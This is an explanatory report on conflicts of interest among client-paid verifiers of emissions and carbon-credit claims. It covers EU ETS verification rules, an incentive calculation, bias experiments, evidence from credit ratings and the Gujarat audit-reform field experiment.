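# Conflicts of interest among paid third-party verifiers of emissions claims

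## How emissions claims are verified and who pays

In emissions verification, an outside firm checks a claim about greenhouse gases. The claim may be that a power station released a certain tonnage of carbon dioxide last year, or that a certain tonnage stayed in a forest because somebody paid to keep the trees standing. In the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), the EU's carbon market, each installation must hand in allowances to match its verified emissions and buy any it lacks. In the markets for carbon credits, a project developer sells each tonne of claimed reduction to a buyer, often a company that wants to set it against its own emissions. Regulators in the EU ETS and buyers of carbon credits can seldom check the tonnage themselves, so they rely on the signed opinion of a verifier, called an auditor in the credit trade and much of the academic literature.

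### The parties and the money

The firm that runs an EU installation, called its operator, needs a permit and a monitoring plan approved by the national regulator, or "competent authority" (European Commission, 2022). The aim is that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". After the year ends, the operator writes an emissions report and hires a verifier to check it. The verifier must be accredited, meaning that a national accreditation body has formally found it competent and impartial enough for the work.

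In credit markets, a registry takes the place of the regulator in the EU ETS. It approves the methodologies (the rules for counting reductions in each type of project), lists the auditors that developers may use, and issues the credits. Two critics of this arrangement described its payments in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast episode from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy: Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The developer must hire and pay an auditor before the registry will issue any credits, and then earns the money back from buyers. The registry earns more when more credits sell.

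| | Installation in the EU ETS | Project selling voluntary credits |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | Operator | Project developer |
| Chooses and pays the verifier | Operator | Project developer |
| Decides which firms may verify | National accreditation body | Registry, through its list of auditors |
| Acts on the opinion | Regulator | Registry, which issues the credits |
| Figure that pays the claimant | Low emissions | High reductions |

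### From contract to signed opinion

The EU ETS has the more detailed procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018). Before accepting a client, the verifier must assess the risks of the job, confirm that its accreditation covers the client's activity, and estimate how many hours the plant will need. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra hours if the data are complicated or errors appear. This guards against the verifier stopping when the budget runs out, but it depends on the client paying by the hour, so each error found can raise the client's bill.

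The operator then gives the verifier its permit, approved monitoring plan, risk assessment, correspondence with the regulator and emissions report, along with a description of how data gets from the meters to the report. If a different firm did last year's verification, the operator must also supply that firm's report.

The verifier uses these documents to plan its testing around three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a figure is badly wrong before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the operator's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too. Auditing textbooks commonly multiply the three. Suppose a fuel figure has a 50% chance of being badly wrong, the plant's controls miss 40% of such errors, and the verifier misses 25% of those that remain. The chance that a bad figure gets through is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. The verifier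 can lower only the third number, by testing more, which takes time. The regulation requires the final risk to be acceptably low but doesn't set a number.

The verifier first checks the totals for odd jumps, gaps and outliers. It then traces figures back to the original meter readings or invoices, compares them with outside data and redoes the calculations. It may check only a sample if its risk analysis justifies doing so. If it finds an error in the sample, the operator has to explain the cause, and the verifier decides whether to enlarge the sample and which part of the data the operator must correct.

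The verifier must normally visit the site to examine the measuring devices, interview staff and check that the report has not left out a chimney or a fuel. The European Commission allows exceptions for simple plants, such as one that burns only natural gas, measured by a meter already subject to legal control. The regulator must usually approve skipping the visit, though not for installations with low emissions. A verifier must always visit an installation that is new to it or that it has not visited in the two preceding years.

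The verifier tells the operator about any misstatement (an omission, misrepresentation or error in the data) or departure from the monitoring plan, and the operator must correct it. Most of these problems may therefore never be reported to the regulator as findings, because the operator corrects them before the report goes out. But the verifier keeps a file of corrected errors, which the regulator can ask to see.

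A reviewer who took no part in the work then goes through the whole file and judges whether the evidence supports the draft opinion. The reviewer must be independent of the work under review, but the article on this step does not require someone from another firm. Last comes the signed report, with one of four conclusions:

- the emissions report is satisfactory;
- it contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct;
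- the verifier could not get enough evidence to give an opinion;
- departures from the monitoring plan leave too much unclear for the verifier to vouch for the figures.

The verifier issues this report to the operator, and the operator submits it to the regulator.

### How wrong a satisfactory report can be

A satisfactory opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" that the report is free from material misstatement. An error is material if, alone or combined with others, it exceeds a set share of total reported emissions, or if it could change how the regulator treats the report. The share is 5% for smaller installations and 2% for the largest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* added 5% thresholds for two new kinds of report and did not change the thresholds for emission reports.

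A plant that emits 105,000 tonnes but reports 100,000 can still pass verification and hand in 5,000 allowances too few. The 5% threshold applies to categories A and B. In the text that Better Regulation reproduces, category B covers plants that averaged from just over 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes a year over the previous trading period, so a plant of this size falls well within it. The 5,000-tonne misstatement is exactly 5% of the reported figure, which reaches the threshold without exceeding it.

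An operator must correct any error the verifier points out, even one below the 5% threshold, and the verifier may treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances. The 5,000 tonnes therefore mainly allow for errors that nobody found. Operators also have some leeway beyond the 5%, because the definition of a misstatement excludes the measurement uncertainty that the monitoring rules already permit.

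The drop from 5% to 2% means that a plant just above the boundary is allowed less error, in tonnes, than one just below it. A plant emitting 500,000 tonnes is allowed an error of 25,000 tonnes, while one emitting 600,000 is allowed only 12,000. The allowance is larger again for very large plants, reaching 40,000 tonnes for a plant emitting two million.

### Measured emissions and baselines that never happened

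All of this assumes a true figure from which the report can deviate. An installation's emissions leave evidence in fuel invoices, meter readings and stock records. The operator gains from a low figure, so the verifier knows to watch for figures that are too low. When readings are missing, for instance, the verifier must check that the operator's substitute method does not understate emissions.

The same operators also report the production data that determine how many free allowances they receive, so a high figure can benefit them financially. Where those data have gaps, the European Commission tells verifiers to guard against both overestimates and underestimates.

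A credit project claims something else, namely a difference:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions

A project's emissions reduction is the difference between its baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the project, and its actual emissions. Actual emissions may be measurable, but nobody can measure the baseline, because it describes events that did not happen. The reduction must also be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the money from credits. If a forest's owner never intended to fell it, paying to protect it saves nothing. A verifier can count the trees, but whether the owner would have cut them down depends on motives, prices and policy. The developer supplies the answer, and earns more if the answer is yes.

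Credits equal the baseline minus the project's emissions, so overstating the baseline inflates the credits by a larger percentage. Suppose the correct baseline is 100,000 tonnes and the project emits 60,000, so it deserves 40,000 credits. If the developer sets the baseline at 110,000, which is 10% too high, the project receives 50,000 credits, which is 25% too many. The percentage error grows as the true reduction shrinks, and a project that reduced nothing can still earn 10,000 credits from the same overstatement.

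Credit schemes require two checks. Validation examines a project's design, including the baseline and the case for additionality, before the scheme registers the project. Verification examines the reductions reported afterwards. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol scheme that issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries, accredited verifiers called designated operational entities did both jobs. The scheme's board suspended some of them. In the EU ETS, the closest equivalent to validation is the approval of the monitoring plan, which a public authority carries out. Credit schemes therefore give paid verifiers a role in assessing project design, where judgement matters most.

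Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that most failed projects went wrong in these assumptions, with developers routinely choosing the ones that yielded the most credits. Her example was the Kariba forest project, which received as much as 30 times the credits it deserved. Remote sites also make verification harder, as does uncertainty about whether the carbon will stay stored (permanence). Coglianese said that even the items on an auditor's checklist tend to be qualitative, such as whether a source is appropriate or an estimate is reliable.

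Auditors also disagree with registries and developers about what an audit covers. Auditors say they check whether a project followed the registry's methodology, in which case a project that follows a generous methodology can pass and still deliver far less than its credits represent. Registries and developers tell buyers that the audit assures the credits are real. Giles said that Verra, the largest voluntary registry, had recently criticised auditors for missing problems outside the methodology, which leaves the scope of the job unclear even to auditors. To judge how far to trust an approval, a buyer needs to know whether the auditor attested that the project followed the methodology or that the credits are real.

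### Why regulators delegate, and the conflict that follows

The Indian state of Gujarat illustrates why regulators often rely on private auditors instead of their own inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a state pollution board responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced private audits, at the plants' expense, to remedy what it saw as the failure of inspections. These audits cover local air and water pollution, but the workload is similar in kind to that of verifying emissions claims. Each team has four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. It visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons and may audit at most 15 plants a year. The board would need more than 1,300 teams, or over 5,300 people,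 to audit all 20,000 plants this way. The actual need is smaller, because the audit rule covers only plants with high pollution potential. The documented motive for using private auditors was the failure of inspections, but it is reasonable to infer that delegation also saves public money and provides expertise the regulator lacks.

EU regulators do some of the work themselves. They approve monitoring plans, rule on most waivers of site visits and can request the verifier's files. The EU has also begun to do without the verifier in one area. Under the European Commission's 2025 amendment, an airline's report on the non-CO2 climate effects of its flights counts as verified if an approved tracking system fills it in with no input or change from the airline. For larger airlines, the verifier of the ordinary emissions report still checks that the flight data match.

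Where a person has to judge a claimant's figures, the claimant usually chooses and pays that person's employer, an arrangement known as the client-pays model. Duflo and colleagues find that firms also choose and pay their auditors, and receive their reports, in financial accounting, food safety, timber and carbon offsets. They went on to test in Gujarat what happens when someone else appoints and pays the auditor. Under the client-pays model, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to shade the truth in the client's favour. EU law requires the verifier to act in the public interest and be independent of the operator, and supports this with accreditation rules, but the operator is still the verifier's customer. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that auditors in the credit market compete for developers' business and know, without being told, that they are unlikely to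 be rehired if they refuse large numbers of credits. Buyers have little reason to push back because they want plentiful credits at a low price.

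## Working out whether a verifier gains by approving a false claim

An auditor who expects to lose a client by rejecting its credits must weigh that loss against the risk of being caught approving a false claim. A short calculation shows when the auditor would gain by approving it. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real verifier.

### The cost of refusing

Suppose a verifier has n clients of equal value and a business worth B, meaning all the profit it expects from them, now and in later years. One client presents a claim that the verifier knows to be false. If the verifier refuses it, the client leaves and the verifier loses B/n. If the verifier approves, it keeps the client but faces a probability p that the false approval comes to light and destroys the whole business. The expected loss from approving is p × B, so approval pays when

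p × B < B/n, or p < 1/n

A verifier with 40 clients gains by approving a false claim if the chance of exposure is below 2.5%. With three clients, which is closer to the position of an auditor serving only the largest AI developers, the threshold rises to 33%. The size of the business doesn't affect the threshold, so a large firm has no more reason to refuse than a small one unless it also has more clients. Limits on workload can therefore strengthen the incentive to approve false claims by capping the number of clients. Under Gujarat's limit of 15 plants per audit team, a firm with one fully booked team would gain by approving whenever the chance of exposure was below 6.7%.

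Real verifiers differ from this one in ways that mostly make approval more attractive. Other clients may hear that the verifier refused a claim. If three of them leave too because they think it is strict, the verifier loses four clients out of 40 instead of one, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 10%. Clients also differ in size, so the threshold depends on the client's share of the verifier's profit. A verifier that earns a fifth of its profit from one developer gains by approving that developer's false claim whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%, even if it has 39 other clients.

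Exposure may also cost much less than B. If the penalty is a temporary suspension that costs a tenth of the business, the threshold for a verifier with 40 equal clients rises from 2.5% to 25%. If three other clients would also leave over a refusal, refusing costs as much as exposure, so approval pays unless exposure is certain.

Even the threat of losing its whole business deters a verifier least where overclaiming is most common, because it can lose the business only once. Suppose 20 of the 40 clients make false claims, and each approval carries an independent 3% chance of exposure. Approving just one wouldn't pay, since 3% is above the threshold. But refusing all 20 costs half the business for certain, while approving all 20 carries a 46% chance of losing everything, so the verifier does slightly better on average by approving them all.

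Some factors make approving a false claim less attractive. Courts can award damages on top of the lost business, which raises the cost of exposure above B. A refused client may also stay. In the EU ETS, for instance, the client may correct its report after an objection and keep the same verifier. The client's threat to leave is weaker when it is less likely to find a more accommodating verifier.

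### Shopping, low fees and other business

A client that can try several verifiers may get a false claim approved even if all of them are honest. If each verifier has a 20% chance of wrongly passing the claim and judges independently, a client that approaches three has a 49% chance of finding at least one that will pass it. The EU rule that a new verifier must see its predecessor's report only partly prevents this, because a verifier that the client approached but never hired leaves no report.

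Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, are a close comparison because a bond's issuer usually picks and pays the agency that rates it. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model an agency that shows the issuer its proposed rating and earns its fee only if the issuer agrees to publish. Over a broad range of assumptions, the market as a whole did better with one agency than with two. A second agency could add information, but it also gave the issuer another chance at a good rating. Paying agencies up front, whatever they conclude, removed their reason to inflate ratings in this model, but issuers could still suppress ratings they disliked. If emissions verification works the same way, a regulator that accredits more verifiers to lower prices may also get more lenient approvals.

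Price competition can lead verifiers to approve false claims even when no client is looking for a lenient verifier. A verifier that charges less than it costs to test the data has to skip tests or lose money, and if it skips them, it may approve a false claim without knowing that it is false. In Gujarat, audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the pollution readings.

A low fee may also be a bid for later contracts. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) describes this practice, called lowballing, among financial auditors. Firms accepted a loss in the first year or two to win a client. They had once billed junior staff at about four times cost, but by the 1990s they commonly billed less than twice cost, and could go below cost when trying to take a client from a rival. A verifier that starts at a loss can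 recover it only if the client keeps rehiring it, so refusing to approve a claim in the first year is especially expensive.

Auditors often sold consulting to the same clients, at a much higher profit than the audit. If a client's consulting work brings in three times the profit of its verification work, refusing to approve a claim puts four times as much profit at risk as it would if the firm sold that client only verification. Firms can pass this pressure on to individuals through sales targets. Phar-Mor, a US discount chain, overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years, and its auditors at Coopers & Lybrand didn't detect it. Investors who sued the auditors argued that the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing in 1988 for selling too few services. The next year he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's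 chief executive. A jury found the firm liable on fraud charges. For a partner in that position, n may be only a handful of clients, even if the firm has many.

### Bias without dishonesty

The calculation assumes that the verifier knows the claim is false, but self-serving bias may lead it to believe the claim is true. This bias is the largely unconscious tendency to read evidence in favour of one's own or one's client's interest. Penalties can deter a verifier from lying, but they have much less effect on one that sincerely believes the claim. The MIT Sloan Management Review article concluded that it was psychologically impossible for auditors to be impartial while their clients hired and fired them.

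Its main evidence came from experiments about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same case papers, and predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did. Paying participants for accuracy made no measurable difference, nor did having them write an essay arguing the other side. When the researchers explained the bias in detail, participants expected their opponents to show it but not themselves. The bias shrank substantially only when participants learned their side after reading the papers, whereas a verifier under the client-pays model knows who is paying before it reads the file.

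For *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman recruited 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors had an average of five years' experience, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in the company.

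Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also gave estimates of the right figures that were more favorable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant. The order in which auditors worked out their own figures and judged the company's made no difference.

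No auditor's fee or next contract depended on these answers, so a real client would probably influence auditors more. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. But the experiment can't show that the bias was unconscious. Because accuracy wasn't rewarded, some auditors may have answered as they thought the role required.

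Two papers almost certainly report this same experiment, so it counts as one piece of evidence. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* gives the same numbers, 139 auditors and five cases, for *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore.

To find out whether people believe their own slanted judgments, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers who were not professionals. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent advising each of them. The agents also gave the experimenter private valuations of the company, and each earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

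In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected their valuations, but on average they estimated the effect at less than $1 million. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some only a small base payment plus any future business the client chose to give them. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee gave valuations that favoured their clients.

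The hope of future business changed what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents with this hope endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. The agents hoping for business weren't being stricter, since two-thirds of the revisions they suggested moved the price further in the client's favour.

The last experiment gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agent and client knew each other. Sellers' agents still gave higher figures, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients showed less bias than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

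A regulator can't safely conclude from these results that bias would remain if verifiers were paid a flat fee or kept apart from their clients. Each experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, about nine per condition, so either experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The agents were also assigned to help one side in a negotiation, whereas a verifier has a formal duty to be neutral from the start.

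*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000) disputed the claim that auditor independence is impossible. King paired 44 students playing managers, who chose how much to steal, with 44 playing auditors, who chose how far to trust them. When managers could send non-binding messages and build up a false record of good conduct, auditors trusted them more and managers stole more. This extra trust disappeared when the auditors had met as a group and knew that the one with the highest damages would be named to the others.

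King concluded that loyalty to colleagues can neutralise the bias, but his auditors misjudged a partner's honesty, which is a different error from misreading ambiguous accounts. In another experiment, which Giles described to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, financial auditors became more biased towards the client when they had to explain their reasoning to a small board. One possible explanation for the difference is that King's auditors feared the consequences of being wrong, while those facing the board only needed a good argument. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that an internal reviewer, such as the one EU rules require, will correct a colleague's bias.

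None of these experiments involved emissions, and nobody can convert an eight-point gap in approvals into tonnes of carbon dioxide. The findings apply best to work as ambiguous as the cases tested, such as judging a credit project's baseline, and less well to recalculating a power station's emissions from gas-meter readings. Even that recalculation requires some judgement, for instance about how large a sample to check. James R. Martin's summary of the 2002 article reports that very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements.

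Emissions work also has features that should strengthen the bias. The verifier knows the people a refusal would hurt, while a falsely claimed tonne harms strangers at a later date. The verifier and client may also work together for years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call professionals' unnoticed drift into partiality "moral seduction". This drift may not require a financial incentive. Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma* describes laboratory work in which auditors came to identify with a client's management even when no money was at stake, and warns against treating client satisfaction as a sign of audit quality.

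In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, his testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Bazerman argued that telling the public about the conflict is unlikely to solve the problem, because people outside the profession also underestimate the bias and so don't discount the auditor's opinion enough.

### Whether reputation keeps verifiers honest

The main argument for leaving the client-pays model alone is that verifiers have a reputation to protect. A verifier's signature is worth paying for only while people believe it. If the verifier is caught approving a false claim and people stop believing its signature, it loses all its future profit, which is much more than one client's fee. The collapse of Arthur Andersen shows that a firm can lose everything.

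This discipline works only if the people who rely on the opinion can discover a false approval and then stop trusting the verifier. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the same comparison as B/n against p × B. Inflated ratings become more likely in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value and fewer investments fail. The model assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues concede is difficult in practice.

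The ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis were a hard test of reputation. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds divided into layers called tranches. Losses reach the safest tranche last, and the issuer benefits when a larger share of the pool earns the top rating, AAA. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the AAA share that one major agency's own model supported with the share the agency approved.

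The agency approved a larger AAA tranche than its model implied in 84% of cases. On average, its adjustments added 12.1% of the pool to the AAA tranche. The weakest deals gained most. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the strongest fifth it hardly changed. The manager's experience and features such as insurance did not explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that the agency was not adding sound judgement to a crude model. In the 2012 journal version, Griffin and Tang concluded that the AAA tranches on average had only the support expected of a BBB rating, which is several grades lower.

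Concern for reputation did not stop ratings from drifting upwards, but these results don't establish that the analysts lied. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang accepted that the evidence of mishandling came mainly from a few embarrassing ones. With little sign of deliberate deceit, the upward drift fits self-serving bias at least as well as fraud.

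A study of one issuer-paid agency also can't separate the effect of who pays from ordinary error. Strobl and Xia (2011) came closer by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues, the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The calculation predicts this pattern when clients differ in size, though the companies were not assigned to agencies at random. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison within a single agency, in which the team monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that won and rated new business.

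Researchers disagree about whether issuers mainly shopped for lenient rating agencies or agencies loosened their standards to keep clients. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that issuers had picked the most generous agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found evidence that agencies loosened their standards. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, and agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This matters for rule-makers because requiring a second opinion helps against shopping but does little if both agencies are loosening their standards to keep the client.

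Rating agencies relied on unusually few customers. Bolton and colleagues cite an official sample of US mortgage-backed securities in which 12 arrangers supplied 80% of the business, an average of about 6.7% each. A verifier with many small industrial clients has less to lose by refusing one of them, so the ratings record may overstate its temptation to approve a false claim.

But the rating agencies were also more likely to be exposed than verifiers are, because a bad bond eventually stops paying and its holders notice. The buyer of a carbon credit that represents no reduction can go on claiming the tonne unless somebody investigates the project. Even then the verifier may lose little. Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that four auditors had signed off on the Kariba forest project and that all four were still auditing.

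## Deciding who appoints and pays the verifier

A regulator that doesn't trust reputation to keep verifiers honest can take away the client's power to dismiss them. It then has to decide who picks the verifier and who pays it, and changing only one of these may achieve little. A verifier paid by the state but chosen by the client still has to please the client to win next year's contract. If the state chooses the verifier but the client negotiates the fee, the client can offer more for a favourable report.

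| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier loses by refusing a claim | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays model | Client | Client | The client's future business | Shopping for a lenient verifier |
| Pool with assignment | Authority, often by lot | Clients, through a common fund | Nothing, if results don't affect later assignments | Bribes and skipped work |
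| Authority hires | Authority | Authority, which may charge clients | Nothing, unless the authority wants approvals | Pressure from the authority itself |
| State pays | Usually an authority | Taxpayers | Nothing, unless the authority wants approvals | Tight budgets and lowest-price tenders |

When an authority assigns the work, a verifier loses little by refusing a claim. The 1/n threshold calculated earlier therefore falls towards zero, and even a small risk of exposure should deter a false approval. But a client can still offer a bribe, and a verifier with a guaranteed fee can save money by skipping the site visit and inventing the readings.

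The authority that appoints verifiers needs to have no stake in the result. A registry that earns money from credit sales would have a reason to appoint lenient verifiers.

### How the Gujarat experiment worked

The strongest evidence on changing who appoints and pays the verifier comes from a field experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution board in 2009 and 2010. The state's audit scheme already had many of the safeguards that reformers propose. It capped each audit team at 15 plants a year, required the board to recertify teams every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and the board could void its reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

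Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board thought them useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to overturn the audit requirement, arguing that the board didn't follow up on the reports.

Prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing proper audits. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 Indian rupees (INR), or about $200. Plants under the old system that disclosed a payment had paid about INR 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly INR 40,000. The three-year limit couldn't solve this problem, because the next auditor faced the same prices and needed clients too.

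The researchers started with 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose half for a new system. They then used the same eligibility test in both halves to drop plants that the audit rule didn't cover. That left 473 plants, with 233 in the treatment group and 240 in a control group that stayed under the old rules.

Each plant in the treatment group had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat INR 45,000, regardless of what it reported. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether a regulator could collect the fees from the plants.

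Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the 20% rate, but the back-check visits were unannounced. If the draws were independent, there was an 89% chance that at least one back-check would follow if an auditor invented readings on ten visits. The colleges held certificates for a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for these clients.

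In the first year, the rules attached no penalty or reward to the back-checks, although auditors may have expected inaccurate reports to cost them future work. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. They scored each pollutant as follows:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts pollutants with different units on one scale. The researchers averaged the water and air scores separately, then weighted the two averages equally. A perfect match scored zero. The formula keeps plus and minus signs, so an overstatement for one pollutant can cancel an understatement for another. A regulator copying the scheme could avoid this by ignoring the signs.

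The most accurate half of the auditors earned INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000, and the least accurate quarter INR 35,000. Average pay stayed at INR 45,000.

The new fee was INR 21,000 higher than the average fee under the old system, but the travel, sampling and laboratory work for a full audit cost about INR 26,000. An auditor who had previously skipped all of that work would therefore, on average, have made slightly less profit per plant by starting to do it.

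### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to make surprise back-checks at control plants. They didn't share these results with the board or use them to set pay, so the readings provided an independent check on the old system.

The clearest example was suspended particulate matter, the fine solid matter in chimney gases. Auditors of control plants reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Very low readings were also more common in the back-checks than in the auditors' reports. An auditor trying only to protect dirty plants would have reported the clean ones accurately, so many auditors seem to have written down a number within the limit without measuring anything.

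Across all pollutants tested, back-checks at control plants found 56% of readings within the limits. The auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher, and this gap is the measure of false compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. Some misreporting remained. For particulates, auditors under the new system still placed 39% of readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

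In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, with plants in both the treatment and control groups. Within the same firm, reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant, compared with a gap of 15 points across all firms. This makes it unlikely that the new system worked by attracting more honest firms. The extra income cannot explain the gap within firms either, because a firm working in both groups had the same income when it audited its control plants.

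The same-firm comparison is less certain when measured against back-checks. The estimated improvement was still sizeable, at 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for all firms, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Back-checks covered far fewer readings than the auditors' own reports, which limits the estimate's precision.

These results fit deliberate misreporting better than self-serving bias. Auditors who invent particulate readings know they are doing so and can stop when the incentives change. Paying for accuracy might have less effect on auditors who sincerely misjudge ambiguous cases, which the experiment didn't test.

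### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 0.5% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% reduced it to 0.11. They argued against capping because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very high.

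The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Plants far above the limits cut their pollution, but generally not enough to comply.

The board's penalties are a likely explanation. When inspectors found a reading below 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to disconnect the plant's utilities. For readings above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. The EU ETS gives operators a more even incentive because they must surrender an allowance for every additional verified tonne, so more accurate verification there might affect more than the worst emitters.

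Duflo and colleagues put the costs of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They called the estimate tentative. It relies on uncertain values for the harm from pollution, and its figure for the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment tested random assignment, fixed fees, back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy as one package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so a regulator can't use the results to estimate the effect of changing only who appoints the verifier or only who pays.

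Adequate fees, back-checks and random assignment probably depend on one another. If a regulator raises fees without checking the work, auditors can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If it adds back-checks but still lets clients choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If it assigns auditors at random without an adequate fee, they can't pay for the laboratory tests.

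The researchers did find some evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants when accuracy pay began. Auditors recently back-checked at a control plant also reported more accurately at other control plants, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too. But the researchers didn't randomise the start of accuracy pay, and they described the evidence on back-checks as tentative.

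The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, so the board would have had gaps in its information even if every auditor had been honest. The researchers suggested assignments of longer than a year for more complex audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

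The results are for local air and water pollutants, and how far they apply to greenhouse gases depends on what a second team can measure. At a power station, the team could take another fuel sample, read the meters and redo the calculation. Nobody can measure a credit project's baseline, so a second team could only offer another opinion. Random assignment and fixed fees would still prevent the developer from influencing who gives that opinion, but verifiers couldn't be paid for accuracy because there would be no true figure to check their work against.

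### Gujarat after the experiment

*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, describes what the board did with the results. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. Because a court order had created the audit scheme, they also needed the High Court's approval, which took until 2015.

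The board then built random assignment and fixed fees into its existing compliance software, but it didn't introduce on-site back-checks. As of 2019, its officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the readings. J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, had announced in a press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, that the new guidelines required double-checking.

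No official gave 3ie a reason for the missing back-checks. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions it found feasible and left the rest for later. 3ie suggested that shortages of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

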